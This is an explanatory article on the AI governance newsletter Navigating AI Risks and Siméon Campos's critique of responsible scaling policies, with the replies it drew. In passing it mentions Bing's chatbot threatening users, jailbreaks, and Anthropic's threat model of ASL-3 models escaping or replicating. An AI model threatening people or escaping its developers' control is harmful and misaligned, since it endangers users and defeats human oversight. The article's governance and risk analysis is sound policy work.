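# Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter on AI governance and catastrophic risk

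## The newsletter, its authors and its changes of format

*Navigating AI Risks* was a free email newsletter about AI governance. Siméon Campos, the founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, launched it with colleagues in April 2023 on the newsletter platform Substack, and SaferAI later used it to send summaries of research papers. Its entry in Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory, lists no paid issues and gives a tagline offering news and analysis for "policymakers, tech buffs, and engaged citizens". When Campos announced the newsletter, he said it was mostly for policymakers, though he thought others might use it to keep up with ideas in AI governance. It stopped around mid-2025.

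The newsletter's declared subject was "transformative" AI, a loose term for systems powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the worry about such systems concerns catastrophic risk, the possibility that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. A system enables harm when, for example, somebody uses it to design a biological weapon or hack a power grid, and causes harm when it pursues its own aim and people can no longer stop it. The distinction is useful because many readers who find a loss of control far-fetched take the risk of AI-designed weapons seriously.

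The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a law firm's briefing on the British government's AI safety summit, quotes the government's definition of them as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because of the word "today's", the models that meet this definition change as the technology advances, and a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whose authors include Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, opens by describing them more loosely as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. The government's definition is more useful for reading the newsletter because it explains how a proposal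 to restrain AI can sound sweeping but affect only a handful of companies.

Governments can restrain those companies by law, or the companies can promise to restrain themselves. With a voluntary commitment, the company writes the terms, decides whether it has kept them and can change them later, while outsiders can do little more than complain. With a binding law, a legislature sets the duty, and a regulator or court can punish a company that ignores it. In 2023 the United States had mostly voluntary commitments. That October, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reported that Congress had not voted on significant AI legislation that year. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies, and had then issued an executive order that required companies to disclose large training runs. An executive order falls between a promise and a statute because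 it can bind companies, but a president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

### The first issue

Campos cross-posted the first issue, "Slowing Down AI: Rationales, Proposals, and Difficulties", on 14 April 2023, according to EA Forum's *Newsletters*, an index page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The timing explains the subject, because three weeks earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, had published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, had signed it.

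The issue began with what the letter did and did not ask for. It concerned only the largest language models, Campos noted in a bullet-point summary, and would have had no effect on most AI systems. That is a dull point and a necessary one, since "pause AI" sounds like a ban on spam filters and medical imaging software too. The summary then gave five reasons for slowing down:

1. A slowdown could prevent a race to the bottom, in which developers skimp on safety because their rivals do.
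2. Society needs time to adapt, white-collar workers above all, because AI is developing so quickly.
3. Governments need time to write basic laws and guardrails.
4. Some experts worry about existential risks, meaning risks to the survival of humanity.
5. People will foreseeably misuse AI, for disinformation and for large-scale hacking.

Only one of the five reasons requires the reader to take human extinction seriously, and Campos attributed that worry to "some experts" without pressing it. This was probably sensible for an audience of policymakers, since a civil servant who thinks the talk of extinction is overblown can still accept the other four. But the reasons do not all support the same policy. Six months might be enough to draft some basic rules, but it would do very little for an accountant whose job is disappearing, and nobody in 2023 had grounds to think it would settle the question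 of extinction.

Campos's summary listed three proposals that differ in when work could resume, and it recommended none of them. A training pause would end after six months, and a shutdown would have no end date. A conditional slowdown would last as long as there are safety failures and high risks for society. This ties the restraint to the problem it is meant to solve, but somebody has to decide what counts as a failure and when a risk is no longer high. The conditional version matters most for what the newsletter published later, because AI companies soon adopted a form of it with themselves as the judges, and Navigating AI Risks attacked that arrangement in October 2023.

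The issue also raised two difficulties with slowing down, which were that coordination is hard and that China could benefit. A laboratory that stops alone falls behind those that carry on, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The same problem arises between states, with no common government to enforce a deal. The race between developers is both the first reason to slow down and the main reason that doing so is hard. A policymaker who read the issue would have learned what the argument was about, but not how to solve the coordination problem.

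One reader suggested to Campos that China had a motive to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, or at least to slow down. The reader supposed that Chinese officials would be "extremely leery" of giving citizens easy access to language models while nobody could reliably control the output, since a chatbot might start talking about human rights or genocide. Yet China could not accept being left out of the race. Campos partly agreed. He thought countries with "strong deontologies", by which he seems to have meant strict rules about what is permissible, would try harder than more tolerant countries to solve "some narrow versions of alignment". He called this "quite reassuring" and took it as a reason to concentrate governance work on the United States.

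The word "narrow" matters a great deal in that reply, because a model that never embarrasses the Communist Party can still help somebody write malware, and a government that has solved its censorship problem no longer has this reason for caution. The argument makes it plausible that Chinese regulators would hold back some public chatbots. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories would train their strongest models more slowly, which is the main concern for people who think China would gain from an American pause. Campos was replying quickly in a comment thread, though, and may well have had more to say.

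The launch drew little attention on the forum, where the index page shows 12 points and one comment for the cross-post. Four days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had started a rival on the same forum, the AI Safety Newsletter, and its first two issues drew 38 and 56 points. Forum votes don't measure how many policymakers, the readers Campos wanted, read either newsletter.

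### The authors and SaferAI

Reletter lists three writers: Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and "Charles", with no surname.

Campos had worked for a year on a language-model start-up in 2021, according to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit where he was a fellow in 2024. He had also co-founded EffiSciences, an organisation that has trained hundreds of French students in AI safety. At SaferAI he took up technical standards, the documents in which industry and government experts set out how to do something properly. He sits as an expert on the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. In July 2023, three months after the newsletter began, the OECD's policy blog published his article on basic safety requirements for AI risk management, which was also the theme of his later criticism. He was still running SaferAI in April 2025, according to *Siméon CAMPOS*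 (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). The OECD's more recent profile, *Siméon Campos*, describes him as founder and board member.

Papadatos has since taken over. When the newsletter started, he was helping to run Safe AI Lausanne, a student group in Switzerland that he had co-founded. The group held a weekly reading group, a seven-week seminar and a ten-day bootcamp for 20 students. From October 2023 he spent about six months at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where he worked on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. He joined SaferAI as a researcher in May 2024, when the newsletter was already a year old, became managing director that September and has been executive director since November 2025. These dates come from his CV on a recruitment site, Stackforce's *Henry Papadatos*. The OECD's profile, *Henry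 Papadatos*, still lists him as managing director, which appears to be out of date.

The third writer signed as "Charles M", and Reletter describes "Charles" as a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. He is very likely Charles Martinet, whose first name, initial and employer all match. The OECD's profile, *Charles Martinet*, lists him as a researcher at that initiative, where he coordinates work on international governance, and as head of policy at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. The identification remains an inference, because neither that profile nor the Oxford Martin School's *Charles Martinet* mentions the newsletter. If it is right, the newsletter had one writer trained in government alongside two from the technical side. Martinet studied international governance at Sciences Po in Paris, and worked in the secretariat of the European Parliament's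 directorate for external policies and in the digital policy unit of the French economics ministry.

SaferAI dates from 2023. The funding platform Manifund describes it as a governance and research nonprofit that focuses on AI risk management, the practice of setting an acceptable level of risk and then identifying, estimating, reducing and monitoring risks against it. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have done this for decades, and SaferAI's staff want AI companies to do it too. SaferAI researches how to quantify risk, especially the risk that language models help people carry out cyberattacks, and works on standards. James Gealy, who leads the standards work, co-leads a European standard on AI risk management and edits an international specification on testing large language models, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. SaferAI also rates AI companies on their risk management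 and has taken part in drafting European rules.

Adam Gleave, who makes grants through Manifund, wrote that SaferAI had quickly become "a reputable and informed source on AI risk management and standards". He gave it most of the roughly $125,000 he had left to distribute. He also worried that fast growth, inexperienced leadership and too many different projects would strain its managers, and he noted that the team planned to try a more focused approach over the following six months. Campos was not drawing a salary at the time and lived on other grants. SaferAI's leaders estimated that it could use more than €2 million in further funding.

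### The SaferAI Roundup

By the time Papadatos and his colleagues were building up this programme, the newsletter had become "The SaferAI Roundup", in which SaferAI promised fortnightly summaries of two or three papers it considered important for AI governance, safety and risk management. SaferAI's staff chose the papers, generated the summaries with a language model and edited them lightly, and they disclosed this at the top of each issue.

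A reader who had subscribed in April 2023 for a guide to a political argument now received a digest of technical literature. Issue 5 of the Roundup covered jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Issue 6 covered what AI means for cybersecurity, issue 7 the automation of science, and issue 8 test-time compute, the technique of letting a model use more computation while answering a question. A policymaker could learn something from any of these, but they are a researcher's topics.

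The work had changed too. For the slowdown issue, somebody had to work out which reasons supported a pause and what stood in the way. For the Roundup, the human contribution was mainly choosing the papers. That can be useful, since far more papers on AI appear in a fortnight than anyone can read, and a good editor's choice of three saves hours. The summaries were less useful, because any subscriber with a chatbot could produce something similar in a minute.

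It is unclear whether subscribers thought along these lines, but they do not seem to have been enthusiastic. In a notice titled "Discontinuing the SaferAI Roundup", SaferAI told readers that it had reviewed interest in the format and concluded that "it was not bringing that much value to our readers". SaferAI wrote in the notice that it had decided to "pause" the Roundup, but about a year later nothing had followed. The reason it gave readers was lack of interest, though its wish to concentrate on fewer projects, which Gleave mentioned around the same time, may have made the decision easier.

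### How often it appeared

*Navigating AI Risks* has closed, and it published an issue every three to four weeks on average, although the directory Reletter labels it "active" and "weekly". In June 2026 Reletter counted 31 issues and dated the latest, the closing notice, to a year earlier. If the newsletter ran from April 2023 to June 2025, it averaged one issue about every 26 days. Reletter rounds its dates to whole years, so the newsletter may have closed some months earlier, which would shorten the average gap to about three weeks.

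Reletter seems to apply its "weekly" label loosely. It also gives the label to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, whose archive shows issue 86 on 24 November 2026, an average of one issue every 16 days since April 2023. That newsletter and *Navigating AI Risks* started within a week of each other and covered much of the same ground, but the Center's came out more often and is still being published.

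An average also doesn't show the change of format. Going by its numbering, the Roundup ran to eight issues, which would span 14 weeks on a fortnightly schedule. Reletter dates issue 8 to "2 years ago" and SaferAI's closing notice to "a year ago", which suggests that subscribers heard nothing for some months in between, although the rounding could exaggerate the gap.

Apart from the eight Roundups and the closing notice, the newsletter published 22 issues. These must include most of what the authors wrote themselves, but public listings have little record of them. The EA Forum's index has only the first issue, and Reletter shows titles for only the latest five, all from the Roundup period. Neither gives a title or date for some 20 issues. Besides the launch issue, the exception is the October 2023 essay on responsible scaling policies, the voluntary documents in which AI companies state which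 dangerous capabilities would make them strengthen their protections or pause. Other people in the field wrote replies to that essay.

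## The argument that responsible scaling policies fail as risk management

In October 2023, Campos published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* in the newsletter and cross-posted it to the EA Forum under his user name, simeon_c. He argued that the safety policies AI companies were writing for themselves left out basic parts of risk management. He expected the policies to do harm by default because policymakers would mistake them for adequate safety rules. His main example was the policy of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He had shown a draft of the article to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and thanked him for his feedback.

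### The policies he was criticising

ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, came up with the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP). Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, listed five things a good policy should contain: the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections the developer needs against them, the tests that would give early warning, whether the developer would pause if its protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check that it was keeping its word.

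One of the group's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a bioweapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting this help and thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it could not control users, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would have to pause development of more such models until its security improved.

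ARC Evals offered responsible scaling policies as a compromise between people who wanted a moratorium on AI and people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would pause only if tests found something dangerous. In the original wording of *Responsible Scaling Policies*, the group recommended measurement "rather than arguing over the likelihood of future dangers". In the essay, Campos mainly argues that people should debate that likelihood.

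Anthropic had published its own policy a week before ARC Evals' post. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it adapted from the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

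| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no risk of catastrophe, like a chess program or a language model from 2018 | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as bioweapon information too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic attackers, rules for users, and tests for ASL-3 abilities |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks allow, or shows early signs of replicating itself | Security that makes theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states, and no deployment until experts try and fail to get dangerous help from the model |
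| ASL-4 | Undefined, apart from some early guesses | A definition before the company first trains an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It promised to test for the next level's abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also accounts for better techniques. It also promised to pause training if a model came close to a level whose security measures weren't ready. Campos did not dispute that these promises were quite specific by the standards of 2023, but he thought they addressed the wrong question.

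### What risk management would require

Campos began from the premise that whoever creates a risk must show that it is below an acceptable level. He wrote that engineers can show that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe because they understand how reactors work and fail. Nobody could show the same for GPT-5, which did not yet exist, because nobody understood how such models worked.

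Campos argued that language models were not proven safe just because they had not yet hurt anybody on a large scale. He cited the physicist Richard Feynman's reflections on the Challenger disaster of 1986. Rocket seals had eroded on earlier shuttle flights, and Feynman warned that surviving such a malfunction does not guarantee surviving the next one. Campos saw similar warnings in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users after months of testing, and in the jailbreaks that no company could prevent. The analogy supports only part of his case. Those failures show that developers lacked full control of their models. But the seals that eroded on earlier flights were the same part that later failed and destroyed Challenger, and it is much less obvious that a chatbot's threats and an AI-assisted pandemic have a common cause.

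He then set out six steps that he said most risk management systems share:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, in terms of both likelihood and severity.
2. List everything that could go wrong.
3. Estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk, and compare them with the limit.
4. Change the project until every risk is within the limit.
5. Monitor the risks while the project runs, in case the estimates were wrong.
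6. Report the results, especially to the people who bear the risk.

His example of a limit is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that reactor designs have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 years. A hundred reactors that only just met this requirement would suffer one damaged core per century on average. According to the figures Campos quoted, American utilities ask for 1 in 100,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about 1 in a million. Accidents are too rare for engineers to get these numbers by counting them, so they estimate how often individual parts fail and work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. Because the limit and the estimate are both explicit, a critic can argue that the limit is too lax or dispute the estimate.

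In this scheme, tests of a model's capabilities belong to the monitoring step, where they check an earlier assessment. Campos objected that RSPs used the tests in place of that assessment.

To show that he was asking for ordinary practice, Campos compared ARC Evals' list with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management guidelines. ARC Evals asked which observations would make scaling unsafe, and it wanted tests that catch warning signs. Under ISO 31000, an organisation specifies how much risk it may take and how it will measure likelihood, then analyses risk sources, scenarios and existing controls. The two were closest on accountability, though ISO 31000 also encourages reporting to the people affected. Anthropic promised to publish test results after it deployed a model, and Campos pointed out that the public has already been exposed to much of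 the risk by then.

Campos was too generous to ISO 31000. He wrote that it ensures that safety measures bring risks below acceptable levels, but in the passages he quoted, an organisation using the standard chooses its own criteria, and its options include "retaining the risk by informed decision". A company could therefore follow the guidelines and still take reckless risks. Campos acknowledged that most people working on European standards considered the ISO documents weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that most risk management standards specific to AI predate frontier models and address narrower systems. The useful part of the comparison is therefore the order of the steps, which starts with setting the acceptable level of risk.

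### Limits without likelihoods

RSPs contain capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, regardless of the likelihood of harm. Campos wanted risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood of a given harm. His example was a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

The difference matters because a capability threshold can be precise and still arbitrary. In one of ARC Evals' examples, a model crosses the threshold if it lets most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as PhD specialists can without AI. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of those people could do it. Nobody can answer that because ARC Evals never stated how much risk of a bioweapon attack the threshold was supposed to allow.

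Campos made the same complaint about Anthropic's use of the word "unlikely". Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model would not itself pose a risk of escape, because it was unlikely to survive in the real world or get past even simple security. He objected that "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a figure below 1 in 1,000, and he called 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarmingly high.

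As an illustration, suppose that each figure is a yearly chance, *p*, that stays constant for five years. The chance of at least one escape in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or about 41%, 4.9% and 0.5%. These percentages are not Campos's, because he did not say that his figures were yearly, but they show how widely the risk can vary when a company calls an escape "unlikely". If an escape then happens, outsiders can't tell whether the company managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

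Anthropic was more candid than Campos's quotation suggests. In the policy's next sentence, it conceded that a stolen ASL-3 model would pose a "significant risk" of catastrophe through misuse and a "small risk" of surviving and spreading. That is hardly complacent, though "significant" and "small" are as vague as "unlikely". Campos also accused Anthropic of calling the risk from misaligned models "speculative", which appears to be a misreading. Anthropic used the word for its guesses about higher safety levels, and it listed models that act autonomously against their designers' intent as one of two main sources of catastrophic risk.

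The best evidence for his complaint came five months later in *Responsible Scaling*, where Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) called Anthropic's policy "a commendable first step" and then tried to work out how much risk its limits allowed. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would reach ASL-4 when AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that the risk from AI would roughly equal the risk from everything else, which for a biological catastrophe may be about 1 in 100 per year. In other industries, the maximum tolerable rate for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 10,000 per year down to 1 in 10 billion. Anthropic's suggested limit was therefore about 100 times too high even by the laxest standard. The comparison is a little harsh, since crossing the limit would trigger further safeguards, but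 a model just short of it would get only ASL-3 protection.

### Risks that nobody looked for

Campos also complained that companies tested for the dangers they had already thought of and did not search systematically for others. He wrote that the engineers at Chernobyl did not think their accident was possible, and that at Fukushima everything went wrong at the same time. He thought RSPs neglected the danger of several capabilities interacting.

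Anthropic had admitted that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive. It had chosen to test for the sources of catastrophe that it thought would arise first and that it could reasonably assess. This is a sensible way to start, but a dangerous model could pass every test if none of them covered the danger it posed. A commenter on ARC Evals' post objected that commitments that depend on "risks that we notice" are clearly inadequate.

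Nuclear accidents are an awkward example for Campos, however. Japan's nuclear industry practised formal risk management before 2011, and Fukushima happened anyway. A systematic search finds more dangers, but it doesn't show how many it has missed. Campos made a better argument in his replies to commenters, where he said that existing tools could cover a very broad set of scenarios in a few days. If that's right, a company has little excuse for skipping them.

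To suggest how much danger remained, he asked forecasters and AI safety researchers around him how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction. Their estimates ranged from above 1% to 5% a year, assuming developers measured capabilities no better than they could in 2023. A constant 5% a year would mean about a 23% chance of extinction within five years.

The survey is very weak evidence. Campos did not say how many people he asked, who they were or how he worded the question. People who choose to work on AI safety are more worried about AI than most, and Campos's acquaintances probably agree with him more than most AI safety researchers do. Later in the essay, when he suggested "catastrophic scaling" as a more honest name, he also switched from extinction to "catastrophic risks" of 1%. Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe includes an event that kills several thousand people. A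 1% yearly chance of that is alarming, but it is a much weaker claim than a 1% yearly chance that everybody dies. Campos's argument doesn't depend on the survey, though. He put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so he only needed to point out that the company had not shown the risk to be low.

### The white knight clause

ARC Evals suggested that developers could write an exception into their policies to cover situations in which a cautious company pauses but its reckless rivals carry on. A developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if it considered the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

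Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it "kills commitments" because every company thinks it is the good one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they must stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say they must keep AI from concentrating power. Each could sincerely invoke the clause against the others. He also expected little from the duty to inform the authorities, because a government that needs a private company to rescue it is presumably not paying attention.

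He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of the exception, reserved for an "extreme emergency" in which AI would help in the defence, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case public as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival would not qualify under that wording.

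Campos was right that ARC Evals' version would fail when it was needed most, because companies in a race are tempted to cut corners. But removing the clause would not have solved the problem. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting a trust that the company had set up, so a company under enough pressure could change its promise. Under the clause, a company at least has to admit that it has stopped being safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still addresses the subject, in an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

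### What Campos wanted instead

Some of his remedies concerned wording. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", because "responsible scaling" implies, before any test, that scaling will continue. He also wanted each policy to state that it was insufficient and unsuitable as a model for regulation, and to point to measures that would be sufficient.

ARC Evals moved some way towards this on 26 October, the day after the essay appeared on the forum, when it revised its page in response to readers. The revised page includes a warning that voluntary commitments will probably be insufficient and are no substitute for regulation. It no longer has the phrase about arguing over likelihoods, but it keeps the name "responsible scaling policies". ARC Evals did not name the readers, so it's unclear how much Campos influenced the changes.

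He also suggested that laboratories promise to adopt the sufficient measures if all other large laboratories did the same, enforcement was reliable, and the government gave permission under antitrust law. This reverses the white knight clause, which lets a company do less if its rivals don't cooperate. His proposal is a better answer to the race, although somebody would still have to organise the agreement.

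His most substantial proposal was an independent forecast. Anthropic (2023), in its announcement of the policy, described the basic idea as requiring safety standards "appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophic risk". Campos noted that the company had fixed its ASL-3 protections while it was still working out how to measure biological risks, so it could hardly know whether the protections were appropriate. He wanted an independent body to pick a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts without conflicts of interest, who would answer questions such as these:

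- How likely is it each year that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals an ASL-3 system?
- If one of them does, how likely is it that the system leaks, or that somebody uses it for bioweapons or large-scale cyberattacks?
- How likely is a catastrophic accident before the tests for ASL-4 give any warning?
- How likely is catastrophic misuse each year?

The panel could then combine its answers. To use invented numbers, if it put the chance of theft at 10% a year and the chance of a catastrophe after a theft at 5%, theft alone would add about 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. Campos split the question up so that someone who thought this absurdly high would have to say whether theft is harder than the panel believes or its consequences milder. He wanted the method to be public, though he accepted that the answers about theft might have to stay private. He guessed that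 five people working full time could produce a solid first version of it in six months.

### Whether anyone can quantify the risk

In the comments, one reader objected that nobody can quantify these risks in a principled way, and that a long risk management procedure would imply that somebody can. The reader thought wrong numbers would be "much worse than underdefined statements". In the reader's view, "we should stop immediately because we don't understand" was a better message for policymakers than any procedure.

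This has some merit. A minister who reads that a disaster has a "0.3%" chance may assume that somebody has measured it, whereas the word "unlikely" may prompt the minister to ask what it means. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent of the failure rates that reactor engineers can get by testing pumps and valves.

Campos called the objection a fair concern. He expected purely numerical assessments to fail in certain ways over the next few years, and the first estimates to be overconfident, as he believed the early ones for nuclear plants had been. But he argued that calibrated estimates expose uncertainty. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Such a forecaster can't give a tiny probability to a disaster in a system that nobody understands, so the estimate reveals ignorance that the word "unlikely" hides.

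He also wanted to check the numbers with scenario analysis and deterministic safety analysis. In deterministic analysis, engineers assume that a particular failure has happened, however improbable, and ask whether the safeguards hold. For an AI company, that could mean assuming that a foreign intelligence service already has the model's weights and working out what it could do with them.

Campos has the stronger argument about describing risk in words. Someone who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" is still estimating its probability, but in a form that nobody can check. Calibration is a bigger problem for him, because nobody can build a track record on a catastrophe that has never happened. He suggested forecasting smaller incidents so that experts would find out sooner when they were overconfident. That would help, but someone who predicts jailbreaks well may know very little about the risk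 of extinction.

More damagingly, when a commenter in the same exchange said that experts could establish only a minimum for the risk, by adding up the failures they already understood, Campos agreed that by default nobody could put an upper limit on it. But his own premise was that a company must show that its risk is below a limit, and a minimum can't show that. If he's right on both counts, an honest assessment could show that a company should stop, but never that it could go ahead.

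Campos seems to have accepted this. He wrote elsewhere in the comments that a real risk assessment would probably "output 'stop'". He thought the risk was too high to keep scaling fully general language models by more than a factor of about 10,000, though developers could probably keep training narrower systems, such as code generators. In the essay, he had presented standard risk management as a request that everybody could easily agree on. As he understood it, the request would have led to something close to the conditional slowdown that the newsletter had described in April. That position is defensible, but a policymaker who agreed to "measure the risks" might not have expected a slowdown to follow.

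In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) agreed with Campos that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, and noted that aviation and nuclear regulators use them. American aviation guidance, for example, limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. But they judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions, and warned that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. So they advised companies to set a risk threshold first, work out which capabilities would push the risk over it, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the developer similarly sets its risk tolerance and models the risks before the final training run, so the remaining work is mostly measurement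 and a search for overlooked dangers.

A company that did this would still have capability thresholds like Anthropic's, but it would have to say how much risk each one was meant to allow. That would answer Campos's question about the life sciences graduates without requiring anyone to believe that a forecast of extinction is accurate to a tenth of a percent. It would not settle whether governments should build on such policies at all, a question that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised in reply to the essay.

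## Whether voluntary commitments lead to stronger rules

Hubinger replied 77 minutes after the essay appeared on the EA Forum. He worked at Anthropic, had helped draft its policy, and agreed with Campos that the existing RSPs were insufficient. He found the essay frustrating because almost all of it argued for that point. He cared more about whether a government that adopts a weak policy now becomes more or less likely to adopt a strong one later, and complained that Campos had given this "one small throwaway paragraph".

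If Hubinger was right, the faults Campos had found were reasons to improve the policies, and opposing them was a mistake. But those faults could end up in law and stay there for decades if Campos was right.

### The case for starting with weak commitments

Hubinger had already said he hoped companies would promise to stop scaling when a model reached certain capabilities, and to resume only when they had met certain safety targets. At first, testers would mostly need to show that a model *couldn't* do something dangerous, which he thought they could do reliably. With more powerful models they would need to show that it *wouldn't*, which nobody knew how to do, and he wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap there. He hoped governments would then make the policies compulsory. Companies would stay paused until researchers understood the inner workings of models well enough to fill the gap.

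He had several reasons to think this was politically realistic. American presidents who get laws through Congress tend to gain influence from it, so he expected early wins to make later ones easier. Governments are also good at making a reckless minority comply once most of an industry has accepted a standard. And companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, so it is easier to get commitments that apply only to later models. The drawback is that companies can easily make such a promise and then find that keeping it means giving up a lot of profit.

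Hubinger expected more laws to follow the first, because "new policy windows will keep arising in rapid succession" as AI became more important to the economy. He thought Campos's argument depended on very short timelines, which he found unlikely.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped to refine the idea of RSPs, was just as clear that they were no substitute for regulation, because some companies would refuse to adopt them and nobody would adequately oversee the rest. He still thought a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he believed they made regulation harder, but in the discussions he had seen, the likely alternative was companies doing less. He also partly agreed with Campos's complaint about the name, since people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" when it causes a 1% risk of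 extinction.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Despite these interests, he wrote that the whole world would have paused AI development if it had been up to him. But he worried about a partial pause, in which some countries stopped while others carried on, or companies stopped training large models while chips and algorithms kept improving. Progress might then be even faster once the pause ended.

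Karnofsky liked RSPs because people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree on what evidence would justify stopping. He expected legislators to treat the companies' promises as a minimum if there was strong political support for regulation, and thought the promises would be better than nothing if there wasn't. This is a good argument because it seems to work in either case, but it fails if the promises themselves reduce the demand for laws, which is what Campos feared.

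### Campos's demand for a precedent

Karnofsky had called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" with people who had different views. Campos replied that they were a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. By that standard, Campos wrote, he could call global limits on computing power a compromise with everyone who disagreed with him, and add a footnote saying that "everyone" meant only people more pessimistic than he was.

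In his main reply, he challenged Hubinger to give evidence of any field in which a safety framework had improved substantially within five years. Aviation and nuclear power had improved a lot, but over decades and after accidents. If the supporters of RSPs were counting on accidents, or on having plenty of time, he wanted them to say so.

He also said that weak rules last because policymakers "satisfice", settling for something good enough to satisfy the people lobbying them and then moving on. His example was the cookie banner, which he said "sucks for everyone" and which nobody had fixed seven years after the EU adopted its data protection law, the GDPR. European technical standards were also slow to change, since by default the standards bodies revised them no more than once every five years. He expected to have to bargain for a shorter interval for AI.

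The cookie banner shows that an unpopular rule can survive, but it is a minor irritation, and legislators have much stronger reasons to revisit a rule they think might get people killed. Campos acknowledged that he was defending a claim about all fields, which is hard to prove, while Hubinger needed only one counterexample. Hubinger doesn't seem to have offered one. It is also unclear how well the history of aircraft and reactors applies to an industry that replaces its main product every few months.

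His complaint about the debate itself was harder to answer. He said that whenever he criticised existing RSPs, their defenders pointed to better ones that might exist later. At the time only Anthropic had published an RSP, so there was little evidence about what later ones would look like, though there is more now.

### Twelve frameworks and their scores

In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, the general name for documents like Anthropic's RSP. Four had done so by that September, when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* puts the number at 12 of the 20 companies that have now made the commitment. Hubinger had predicted that other companies would adopt RSPs under enough pressure, and this is roughly what happened, although the pressure came partly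 from governments.

SaferAI has tried to measure whether the frameworks are any good. Chow (2024) reported its first ratings in the Time article *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. SaferAI graded six companies on how they looked for flaws in their models, worked out possible threats and reduced the risks. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". It rated Mistral, the only one of the six missing from the table below, "very weak".

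In July 2025 SaferAI published new scores, this time as percentages on 65 criteria. Campos told the news site Semafor that writing plans down at all had been "a big step" for many companies, though many plans were still far from adequate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) then extended the work to all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Latest version of the study |
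|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5, "moderate" | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | "Very weak" | 22% | 21% |
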